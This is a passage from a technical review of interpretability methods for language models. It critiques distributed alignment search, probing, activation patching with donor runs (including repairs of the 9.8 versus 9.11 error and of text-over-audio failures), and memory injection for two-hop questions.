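L(d) = average of −log p(y\* | recipient prompt, h replaced by h′)

where y\* is the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap, here "John". This is where the desired answer enters. In a repair, y\* would be the gold label. The loss rewards any direction that gets the model to say y\*, whatever the model does with that direction when nobody edits it. The usual score has the same weakness. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines this score, interchange intervention accuracy, as how well the outputs of the network and the algorithm agree after matching swaps.

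A perfect alignment score does not always show that a network represents the variable being tested. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found perfect alignments in both of its experiments. One was for lexical entailment, which holds when one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Further analysis showed that this representation could be decomposed into the identities of the words. Replacing the words with those from another example also replaces the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the network had a separate variable for entailment.

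### A direction that the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network to show how DAS can mislead. It takes a number x and gives its three hidden units the values x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit passes x to the output, because the first varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

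The next table shows what happens when a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Patched part | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| All three units | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First and second units, in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| One direction, the sum of the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, d = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along d by 4/√2, so the edit adds (4/√2)d = (2, 2, 0). All of that difference comes from the first unit, but the edit spreads it equally over the first two units, and the second unit's share affects the output. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts, even though the third unit still has its old value.

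The same effect could occur in a transformer's MLP. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space cannot affect its output. Activity along those dimensions can still track a variable.

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0), which earlier work had found made no significant contribution to the name task. They also ran it on the residual stream after that layer, which does carry the position signal. In the table, a fall of more than 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the repeated name on average.

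| Patched part | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

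Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, so the learned direction did something that the MLP doesn't do on these prompts. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot reach the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so DAS can succeed there even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

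They found the same dependence in single-direction edits that approximate ROME. Without the disconnected part, these edits had rewrite scores below 0.001. This dependence may explain why ROME works at layers that causal tracing did not pick.

### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. The developers of DAS, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), object to this name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion would also reject the toy network's third unit, which is the real route. The unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8.

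This result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which gives an output of 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the drop larger, but it makes the drop smaller. The test still fails on the toy network because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. With a single output, every direction that affects it leaves the same remainder. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this limitation.

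Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against some of the experiments. They interpret an accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, and they point out that the other measure can move without any change in behaviour. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure in their original paper, arguing that several components usually share a task and that three shifts of this size together would change the answer.

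In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They trained a new direction for every pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer. It would be surprising if DAS could not find one.

Both groups nevertheless agree on what happens in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues expect the effect to be common in MLPs. Their run of DAS reached 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP, and they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. They reject the word "illusion" because the edit reveals a real fact about what the network can be made to do. That is fair, but to diagnose a failure, we need to know which route the model takes without the edit. An edit that opens a new route cannot confirm that, whether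 or not we call the effect an illusion.

### How the objective inflates the effect

It is also odd that the learned direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine, shifted the preference by 140.7 per cent, more than the whole residual stream that contains it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether such an excess comes from the network or from the training objective.

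The output measure z is the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's. Effects are expressed in units of the total effect T, the change in z when the donor's prompt entirely replaces the recipient's. The reference for the learned edit is G, the change in z from patching the whole state at the place where the edit acts. Patching the whole state involves no training, so G measures what the network itself passes through that place. At the last state before the output, called the readout, G equals T exactly because the prompt can affect the answer only through that state.

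For small changes, the effect of swapping one direction d is

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Δ is the difference between the donor's state and the recipient's, and w is the direction in which z increases fastest. If a set of perpendicular directions spans the whole state space, their effects add up to G. Some of these directions can therefore have a combined effect larger than G only if the rest move the output in the opposite direction.

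The toy network shows the sum at work. Patching all three units changes the output by 4. The illusory direction also contributes 4 and the third unit contributes 4, while the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, contributes −4. An edit that omits the negative part can overshoot. The largest possible effect of one direction, as a multiple of the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between Δ and w. In the toy network θ is about 72 degrees, so some direction changes the output by 8.3 and gives 9.3 where the donor run gives 5. At the readout of language models, on tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees. By the formula, the best single direction would then have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

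Cross-entropy, the loss in the DAS objective above, keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises towards 1, so minimising it pushes d towards this maximum. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the readout, training with cross-entropy gave an effect above T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed T. The median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across models.

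Changing only the objective removed most of the excess there. With a squared error that penalised any departure from T, the learned effect was typically within 3 per cent of T. Another objective, CDAS, matches the donor's whole next-token distribution, and its median effects were between 0.91 T and 1.06 T.

Inside the network, most locations carry only part of T, and training toward T no longer helps. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested six small models at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. Cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded the whole-state patch at 16,489 of them. Its median excess across all locations was 0.11 T, and training with squared error toward T still gave an excess of 0.09 T. When they trained with squared error toward G instead, the learned effects stayed close to G. The effects of an untrained direction, the difference between two average states, also stayed close to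 G.

Training an edit to match G, the network's own effect, removes the excess. But the edit will then have roughly that effect by construction, so the size of its effect is not evidence that training found the right direction.

Some of the excess comes from changes in later attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B was given a movie review containing the word "cherished". Patching the whole state at that word in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 T, but DAS moved it by 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unedited run, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 T. The learned direction had mainly made later tokens pay more attention to "cherished". Over all the mapped places, holding attention removed 58 per cent of the summed excess and preserved 90 per cent of the summed whole-state effect.

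An inflated effect can also be mistaken for a better repair. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places with an excess, DAS produced the desired answer significantly more often than the whole-state patch did. The same problem affects CausalGym, which ranks localisation methods by the size of their effects. On this benchmark, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching, although it changes only part of the same state.

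The evidence is limited because the mapped models are small, none of the models had instruction training, and the edits inside the network used only one direction. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The test measures how much of an effect the network produces, and a direction may track the right variable but move the output too far.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a rotation, so the parts it swaps are linear directions in the model's state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which an invertible function translates the state into the algorithm's variables and a leftover part for everything irrelevant. The researcher swaps a variable and then translates the result back.

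If that function can take any form, it can carry out the algorithm itself. Suppose a network receives two bits and reports whether they are equal, and its hidden state is different for each of the four inputs. Consider three hypotheses: the network stores the first bit, the second bit, or only the answer. An unrestricted function can arrange the four states in a two-by-two grid, with any of these variables along one side and an input bit other than that variable along the other. Every swap then produces the hidden state of a real input whose output fits the hypothesis. All three hypotheses score 100 per cent, so the score does not distinguish between them.

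Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the approach becomes vacuous when nothing restricts the map. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues also found that even a linear map can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and suggested that the map may be learning the task. This is possible because the training objective includes the answers. The same was true of the trained edits at random heads that Wang and Veitch tested.

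### Probes that read well and steer badly

A probe avoids this particular leak because it is trained to read a variable, without using the model's output. It can still pick a direction that the model doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), in a setting where they could calculate the correct output after every edit.

They used Mess3, an artificial process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. A small transformer, which sees only the symbols, predicts the next one. An ideal predictor would keep an oracle posterior b, with one probability for each hidden state. The correct probability of the next symbol x is then

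P(x) = Σ b(s) T(s, s′) E(s′, x)

summed over the current state s and the next state s′. T gives the chances of moving between states and E the chances of each symbol. An experimenter can therefore push the model towards any chosen posterior and know exactly what it should predict.

Emneby and colleagues compared DAS with an ordinary least-squares probe and a ridge probe, which adds a penalty λ on large weights. In a coordinate system where the activity along different directions is uncorrelated, a probe trained on n examples gives each direction the weight

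weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Without the penalty, a direction with almost no variance can get a huge weight. Suppose one direction has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, while a direction that the model uses has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1. The first gets a weight of 10 and the second 0.5. With the penalty, if λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.48.

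| Method | Error in reading the posterior | Error in the output after steering | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decoded the posterior most accurately by far, but steering with it had almost no effect. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. Testing on new data would not have revealed the problem, because the probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences.

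The low steering error of DAS is unsurprising because it was trained on the correct outputs. For the ridge probe, Emneby and colleagues used the correct outputs only to choose the penalty from about a dozen values, based on how well each probe steered. The probe still ended up close to DAS, which suggests that both found something the model uses.

The pattern was similar in Llama-2-7B, where the variable was a person's year of birth, but the edits removed less of the error. The least-squares probe had a steering error of 13.7, no better than leaving the model unedited. The ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1 and DAS reduced it to 6.4, so about half remained.

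### Checking a learned edit

Testing on held-out pairs catches an edit that has memorised its answers, such as a direction trained on a single pair of facts, but not an edit that uses a route that works for every pair. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, places and sentence templates. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, cross-entropy DAS exceeded T on held-out templates of the name task in all 13 cases with two names.

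Limiting an edit's capacity keeps the map from producing the answer by itself, but a single direction is enough for both the toy illusion and the inflated effects. Researchers also need to count the choices made outside the edit. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains DAS with several subspace sizes and keeps the best, while Boundless DAS, used in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size during training. In both cases, the desired answers help to set the capacity. A useful control is to restrict the search to directions where edits should not work. When Emneby and colleagues restricted DAS to the 100 directions that the least-squares probe in Llama weighted most heavily, it found none that changed the output.

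Comparing the edit with a whole-state patch would have flagged the MLP direction, whose effect was 46.7 per cent, against −8 per cent for the whole MLP. Whether this comparison detects an illusory direction depends on which units the full patch includes. In the toy network, the illusory direction changes the output by 4, and so does patching all three units, because that patch includes the third unit. Patching only the first two units in full changes nothing, which shows that the learned direction opened a new route.

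Testing whether an edit works through the model's natural route requires evidence about the parts that write a signal and the parts that use it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) counts tests of alternative pathways as stronger evidence for a mechanism than an edit that merely has the predicted effect. Makelov and colleagues provided evidence about both sets of parts for their direction in the residual stream. The heads known to send the position signal write along this direction. The researchers also calculated, without training on any desired answer, which direction most shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for unrelated directions. Patching along this untrained direction lowered the preference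 for the right name by 111.5 per cent, and patching the whole stream lowered it by 123.6 per cent.

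## Copying activations from a run that answers correctly: the 9.8 versus 9.11 error

Unlike DAS, plain activation patching involves no training, but the answer can still leak in if the model answered the same question correctly in the donor run. This problem affects a repair of a well-known arithmetic mistake, in which several language models rank 9.11 above 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a version of the mistake that depends on the prompt's format and reported repairing it in all 1,000 trials.

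Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, answered correctly when the prompt was "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:". When the same question had "Q:" in front and "A:" after it, the model chose 9.11 every time. Earlier work with a tool called Monitor had linked the error to neurons that respond to the 11 September attacks and to Bible verses. According to Sandoval, damping those neurons cut the error rate by 21 per cent.

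### Searching for a place to patch

Sandoval used the simple prompt as the donor and the Q&A prompt as the recipient. The first patches copied the full output of layers between 20 and 30, and the model produced strings such as "://://" instead of an answer. Layer 25 had stood out in the logit lens because the token "9" became much more likely there in the simple format than in the Q&A format. But "9.8" and "9.11" both start with "9", so this measurement can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

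The next patches copied only the output of the attention layer and let the MLP recompute. This worked at layer 10 and nowhere else.

| Part copied from the simple prompt's run | Reported success |
|---|---|
| All of layer 10 | 0% |
| Layer 10, MLP only | 0% |
| Layer 10, one attention head | 0% |
| Layer 10, all 32 heads | 100% |
| Layer 10, any 8 even-numbered heads | 100% |
| Layer 10, 7 or fewer even-numbered heads | 0% |
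| Layer 10, any set of odd-numbered heads | 0% |
| Layer 9 or 11, all heads | 0% |

The patch also worked only with at least 60 per cent of the donor's attention pattern, with no partial success below that. Copying the other way, from the Q&A run into the simple one, produced the error every time.

Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers while odd-numbered heads do something else. That would be very strange, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and a head's number is only a label. Sandoval's explanation for the threshold of eight also contradicts the reported result that sets of seven heads always fail. In this explanation, five internal features must all be active, each even head contributes to two or three of them, and eight heads guarantee all five while seven guarantee only four. But if every set of eight even heads covers a given feature, at most seven of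 the 16 even heads can lack it. A set of seven then misses that feature only if it consists of exactly those seven heads, so with five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven can fail.

The reported size of the search is doubtful too. Testing every subset of the even heads and every subset of the odd heads means 131,070 subsets, or about 6.6 million runs at the stated 50 trials each. Sandoval gives a total computing time of four to five hours, running one prompt at a time, which would require more than 360 answers a second. The introduction to *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* also states that no subset of the 32 heads works, while one caption reports 100 per cent success for single even heads, and an appendix lists the failing Q&A prompt as the one that succeeds. The layer 10 patch may well work as described, but the claims about heads need replication before anyone relies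 on them.

### One question asked a thousand times

The 1,000 trials appear to be repeats of a single question. Sandoval never states this, but describes no other question for the main result. Sandoval set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked its most likely token, and fixed the random seed. Every repeat should therefore give the same result. The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 99.7 to 100 per cent, which assumes independent trials, but identical repeats provide about as much evidence as a single trial.

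Some of the reported error rates don't fit this set-up. The Q&A and simple formats have rates of 100 and 0 per cent, as expected from a deterministic model, but the rate for the model's official chat format is given as 95 per cent in one place and 100 in another. A comparison of six models, run 10 times each, includes rates of 5, 25, 85 and 95 per cent, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10.

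Sandoval did try four other pairs of numbers:

| Numbers | Simple format | Q&A format | Repaired by the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | 100% |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | 0% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | – |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | – |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | – |

The error occurred for two pairs, and the patch repaired one of them. But *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* claims in one place that the patch works whenever the error occurs, and in another that it succeeded on four of five pairs. Sandoval suggests that two-digit numbers split into tokens differently, which could explain the failure on 10.9 and 10.11. Another possible cause is an unsuitable donor run, since the model's answer to that question was unclear even in the simple format.

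The paper does not report testing the patch on the three pairs that the model already got right, which could have shown whether the patch spoils correct answers. Sandoval also did not swap the order of the numbers. In "9.8 or 9.11" the right answer comes first, so a patch that merely pushed the model towards the first number would also have scored 100 per cent.

### What the donor run had already worked out

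The donor run had processed both numbers and would go on to answer correctly, so the copied activations could have produced the answer "9.8" in several ways. They could have repaired a faulty step, such as attending to the digits after the decimal point, or carried over the result of a comparison the donor run had already made. They could also have carried over the effect of the simple format. In that case the patch amounts to changing the prompt, and its success only repeats the original observation that the model does better with that prompt.

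How much could leak depends on what Sandoval copied, and the paper describes two edits. One replaces the attention layer's output, including the content the heads moved. The other replaces only the attention weights, which determine how strongly each head attends to each token, while the content still comes from the recipient. The second edit transfers less, although weights that favour the larger number would still reveal the answer. The prompts were also misaligned, because Sandoval matched activations by position and the Q&A prompt starts with an extra "Q:". Values computed at one word were therefore copied to another.

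The patches at layers 11 to 28 didn't help, although later patches would normally be more likely to transfer a finished answer. Their failure is some evidence against such a transfer, but it is weak because each patch copied only what a single attention layer added to the residual stream. If several layers together promote an answer, patching one may not be enough. Changing the donor would give better evidence.

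### Donors from another question

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, patched models that had trouble with redefined words. A typical prompt defines "small" as "big" for a game, then asks for a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the usual meaning favours "tiny". The donor prompt is the same except that a bland word such as "item" replaces "small" in both places, so nothing competes with the definition.

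The patch copied the residual stream at three positions: the word being defined, the word that defines it ("big"), and the repeated word in the question. If M is the logit of "big" minus the logit of "tiny", recovery is

R = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_neutral − M_conflict)

An R of 1 means the patch restored the whole margin of the neutral prompt, and an R below 0 means the patch was worse than no patch. Wang tested five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on up to 32 items each.

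| Source of the copied activations | Average recovery, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Same item at all three positions | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Same item, except at the defining word | −4.26 to −0.54 |
| Another item at all three positions | −4.16 to −0.58 |

A donor from another item therefore reversed the recovery, which rules out the idea that any neutral activations would do. The answer could still have leaked, though. Another item usually has another answer, so its donor might carry "cold" into a question whose answer is "big", which would lower the margin. The separate logits are consistent with such a leak. In Gemma-2-2B, the same-item patch lowered "tiny" by 3.7 and left "big" almost unchanged, while the patch from other items lowered "tiny" by 5.8 and "big" by 8.0. Wang acknowledges this gap and notes that closing it would require a donor with the same target word. An item in which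 a different word means "big" would provide one.

The same experiments show the danger of patching too early. The two prompts differ only in the defined word and the repeated word. Near the input, the state at each of these positions is still close to the vector for its token, so copying both states is almost the same as typing "item" in place of "small". Wang makes this point about patches at those two positions. In three of the five models, the full patch worked best at layer 2 or 3, so recovery there may show little more than that the neutral prompt works.

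A researcher can also choose a donor that keeps what they think is missing and changes everything else. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) does this with patterns of three arbitrary words. In each prompt, the third word repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The model sees some complete examples and then has to finish a new one. Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 17 per cent of the time after one example and 99 per cent after ten.

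The circuit Wessel studied has three groups of heads. The first replaces words with abstract variables, the second computes which variable comes next, and the third retrieves the corresponding word. Copying the outputs of all three groups from a ten-example run into a one-example run raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. Wessel argues that the patch did not just inject the answer, because that should have given the full 99 per cent. This isn't convincing, since the patch replaced only some heads, and the other heads' contributions can outweigh an injected answer. Patching only the retrieval heads, which carry the word itself, was enough to reach 67 per cent.

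The shuffled-token control is much stronger evidence because the donor follows the same rule with entirely different words, so the word it was about to produce doesn't appear in the recipient's prompt. Wessel patched only the middle group of heads. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA reached 83 per cent with both shuffled and matched donors, so the patch must have carried something like the rule. In Gemma, shuffled donors produced 69 per cent of the effect of matched donors, and in Qwen 3-4B only 52 per cent, which suggests that the patches in those models also carried information about particular words.

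A patch that carries only the rule still determines which of the two words in the question is right, because there are only two possible rules. The task was to infer that rule from the example. The experiment therefore shows that the later heads can apply a rule they receive, but it doesn't show where the inference went wrong. Even when the prompt contained two words and no examples, so that no answer was right or wrong, donors that followed ABA made Gemma repeat the first word in 56 per cent of cases, and donors that followed ABB made it repeat the second in 73 per cent.

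### Giving each explanation its own answer

Shuffled donors rule out one kind of copying. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) goes further by arranging the inputs so that each explanation predicts a different output. He and Wu designed the test for an idea from a theory of consciousness, that separate processes use information broadcast to all of them, but it applies wherever one part of a network passes information to another.

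In a small language model with 6.9 million parameters, one module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is. The model needs both to answer "Where is the football?" The first module might send a person's name to the second, which looks up that person's location. In a model where the first module can read everything, it might instead send the finished answer, which the second only passes on.

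| Input | Holder of the football | Jeff's location | Bill's location | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jeff | room | hospital | room |
| Donor | Bill | – | kitchen | kitchen |

He and Wu copied the first module's message from the donor run into the recipient run. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer stays "room". If it passes on the donor's answer, the output is "kitchen". If it takes the name "Bill" and looks it up in its own records, the output is "hospital", which isn't the answer to either original input.

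In a two-value patch, Bill would be in the hospital in both inputs. Passing on the answer and looking up the name would then both give "hospital", so no number of trials could tell them apart. The 9.8 patch has the same problem, because the donor's answer is also the answer that a repaired comparison would give.

Across four trained models, the output was the recombined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2 per cent), compared with 0.4 per cent when nothing was copied. It was the donor's answer in only 1.0 per cent of cases. He and Wu chose the cases from the facts in the inputs, before seeing any outputs, so they could not favour cases that came out well.

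They also checked that the test can give the opposite result. They trained two models with the same architecture, in which the first module had access to all the facts. While training one of them, they scrambled the second module's records so that only the first module could compute the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and a two-value patch made both give the donor's answer in every case. With three values, the model with scrambled records gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other gave the recombined answer in all 512.

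In a further experiment, He and Wu left the donor's message in place but restored the second module's original memory queries, the signals that select which record the module reads. This brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the message worked by changing which record the module looked up.

These results come from models built to make the test exact. On a task where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct names a person and later looks up that person's code in a table, the same kind of patch raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The effect is clear but much less complete than in the purpose-built models, and researchers have to know which state contains the name before they can run the test.

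A similar test of the 9.8 repair would take little work. The donor could be "7.85 or 7.9" in the simple format, which Llama answers correctly and where the larger number comes second. The recipient would be "9.8 or 9.11" in the Q&A format. An output of "7.9" would mean that the patch copied the donor's answer. An output of "9.11" would mean that the patch did nothing or that it copied the position of the donor's answer, "the second one". Only "9.8" would support the claim that the patch restored the comparison. A failure would be harder to interpret because the copied outputs might also contain the wrong digits, so the test could support the diagnosis more easily than refute it.

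### Models that follow text over sound

Donor controls change the interpretation of a larger repair that Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Text Following*. They studied models that accept both recordings and text. In one example, the model hears an alarm that sounds continuously, reads the description "The sound is not constant", and must decide whether the sound is constant. When the text and recording conflicted, the models usually followed the text. Across five models and four tasks, accuracy was 97.9 per cent when the two agreed and 18.0 per cent when they didn't. When Gao and colleagues removed the misleading sentence and kept the recording, accuracy rose to 76.6 per cent. In 64.1 per cent of conflicts, adding the sentence switched the model's preference from the recording's answer to the sentence's.

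They then copied residual-stream states from the run without the sentence into the run with it. They used only cases where the donor run was right and the recipient run was wrong, so selecting the donors required the gold label.

| Position of the patch | Share of answers repaired |
|---|---|
| Last position, where the answer begins | 0.81 |
| Recording | 0.00 |
| Question and instructions | 0.00 |

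Gao and colleagues conclude that the models process the audio correctly and go wrong when selecting an answer. The zero for the recording supports this less than it seems to. In their example, the recording comes before the misleading sentence, and these models process input from left to right, so the states at the recording should be the same in both runs. Copying them from one run to the other would then change nothing, wherever the fault is. The zero for the question is more informative because the question comes after the misleading sentence, so its states can differ between runs.

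They also tried donors from other recordings. In six combinations of model and task, donors with the same correct answer repaired 380 of 432 cases, while donors with a different correct answer repaired 0 of 768. The patch therefore works with the wrong recording as long as the correct answer is the same, which suggests that it leaks the answer itself. The study of redefined words had no same-answer donors.

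The effect of a patch again depends on where it is applied. In another test, Gao and colleagues patched the positions of the misleading sentence. At the first layer, even patches from donors with a different correct answer had a repair rate of 0.82, probably because they overwrote the sentence before the model had used it. The rate fell to 0.43 by layer 8. An early patch changes what the model reads, and a late patch at the last position changes the answer it is about to give, so neither isolates the step at which the misleading sentence led the model to the wrong answer.

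Probes give better support for the claim that the model still has the recording's answer. In one model, on a task with six kinds of vocal sound, probes could identify the correct sound from late states with about 90 per cent accuracy, with or without the misleading sentence. But a probe trained on runs without the sentence was right only 8.7 per cent of the time on runs with it, below the 17 per cent expected from guessing. This probe was probably detecting the answer the model was about to give, which was now the text's answer. Information about the correct sound was still in the late states, but in a different form.

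### A correction that needs no gold label

Gao and colleagues turned the comparison of the two runs into a decoding rule, a procedure that adjusts the model's scores as it answers. The rule, called GACL, doesn't change anything inside the model. It runs the model once with the text and once without, and moves the first set of scores some way towards the second:

s = s_text + α(s_audio − s_text)

α = λ × N × R, limited to the range from 0 to 1

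N is 1 if the two runs give different answers and 0 otherwise. R measures the confidence of the run without the text. It is the lead of that run's top answer over its second, divided by a constant τ and capped at 1. The constant λ sets the overall strength. N and R act as a gate, and neither uses the correct answer.

Suppose the text's answer leads by 2 when the sentence is present, and the recording's answer leads by 3 when it is absent. Moving the scores by α changes the lead of the recording's answer from −2 to −2 + 5α, so the answer changes if α is above 0.4. With λ at 0.5 and a confident reference run, α is 0.5 and the recording's answer leads by 0.5.

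| Rule | Accuracy gained on conflicts | Accuracy lost when text and sound agree |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the answer without the text | 66.5 points | 13.3 points |
| Fixed α, no gate | 38.4 points | 4.6 points |
| GACL | 45.8 points | 2.1 points |

Switching outright repairs the most conflicts, but it breaks many answers where accurate text was helping a model that processes audio poorly. In the worst combination of model and task, the score fell by 45 points. GACL uses no label for the item it is correcting, but Gao and colleagues used 200 labelled examples per task to choose λ and τ. This tuning matters little, since one setting for all models and tasks kept 91.2 per cent of the benefit on their main measure. The rule also worked without retuning on conflicts between images and text, where it raised a small vision model's accuracy from 43.0 to 83.5 per cent.

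The rule can only recover information the model already gets from the audio. On a task about the emotion in a speaker's voice, the models were right less than half the time even without the misleading text, and GACL gained 8.9 points, compared with 52.6 on the other tasks. The rule also needs a second run, which raised the time per answer from 0.15 to 0.28 seconds in one test. Someone also has to specify which part of the prompt to remove.

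GACL's success adds little evidence about the fault beyond the original comparison. GACL will work whenever the model answers correctly without the text, regardless of how the text affects the model internally. Gao and colleagues derive the rule from their patches. Ranking the candidate answers by the patches' effects on them gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the difference s_audio − s_text (a correlation of 0.93). A patch that copies a nearly finished answer from one run to the other would produce the same agreement.

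The rule also builds in one fact about the answers, that the recording is right, which was true of every conflict in the tests. SHIFT relied on similar knowledge, since the people who removed gender features knew that the task was about occupation. If a recording is noisy and the transcript is accurate, the two runs will again disagree, and a confident mishearing will open the gate and pull the model away from the correct text.

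## Supplying the missing step in two-hop questions

A language model may correctly state that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his wife, yet fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to take two steps, or hops, first finding the performer, called the bridge entity, and then the performer's spouse. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with naming this failure the compositionality gap in 2023.

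Because the missing step is so easy to name, it is tempting to repair the failure by handing the model that step.

### Adding the missing name

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, proposed that models fail on such questions because their attention layers don't recall the bridge entity. Their repair adds it by hand, as a "memory". For the example question, the memory would be "John Lennon", and the procedure would be:

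1. Make a vector B with a 1 for each token of "John Lennon" and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.
2. Convert it into the model's internal coordinates with B\* = B W_Uᵀ, where W_U is the matrix that normally turns the model's final state into logits.
3. Add τB\* to the output of one attention layer, where τ sets the strength.

They tested two sizes of GPT-2 on 106 handwritten prompts and 1,000 prompts generated from a database. For each combination of model and prompt set, they tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15 and reported the best setting. As a control, they injected common words at that setting.

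| Model and prompts | Answer's average probability before | Average change, right memory | Average change, common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 8.7% | +45% | −7.6% to −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 15.7% | +68% | −9.8% to −4.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 0.086% | +424% | −17.1% to +1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 0.2% | +204% | +3.5% to +17.6% |

The changes are relative increases in probability, so they don't show how many answers became correct. If an answer's probability starts at 0.086 per cent and rises by 424 per cent, it ends up at about 0.45 per cent, and the model would still almost never give that answer.

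The person choosing which memory to inject must already know that John Lennon performed "Imagine". Sakarvadia and colleagues took each memory from a matching prompt that named the subject. At best, a successful injection shows that the later layers can use Lennon's name once they have it. Replacing "the performer of Imagine" with "John Lennon" in the prompt would test the same thing, and neither test can show why the model didn't retrieve the name on its own.

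On the generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of 0.07 per cent when the prompt named the subject, slightly less than when the prompt only described it. A missing bridge entity therefore can't have been the main obstacle, yet the injection had its largest effect on these prompts. The injected vector may be acting on the output more directly. It comes from the matrix that computes the logits, so it favours the injected words and any words with similar output vectors, which could include "Yoko".

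The common-word control shows that the memory's content matters, but it doesn't distinguish a lookup from a loose association. A better control would inject "John Lennon" into "The birthplace of the performer of Imagine is". If "Yoko" gained as much there, the injection would only be promoting words associated with Lennon.

### Sending a later state back

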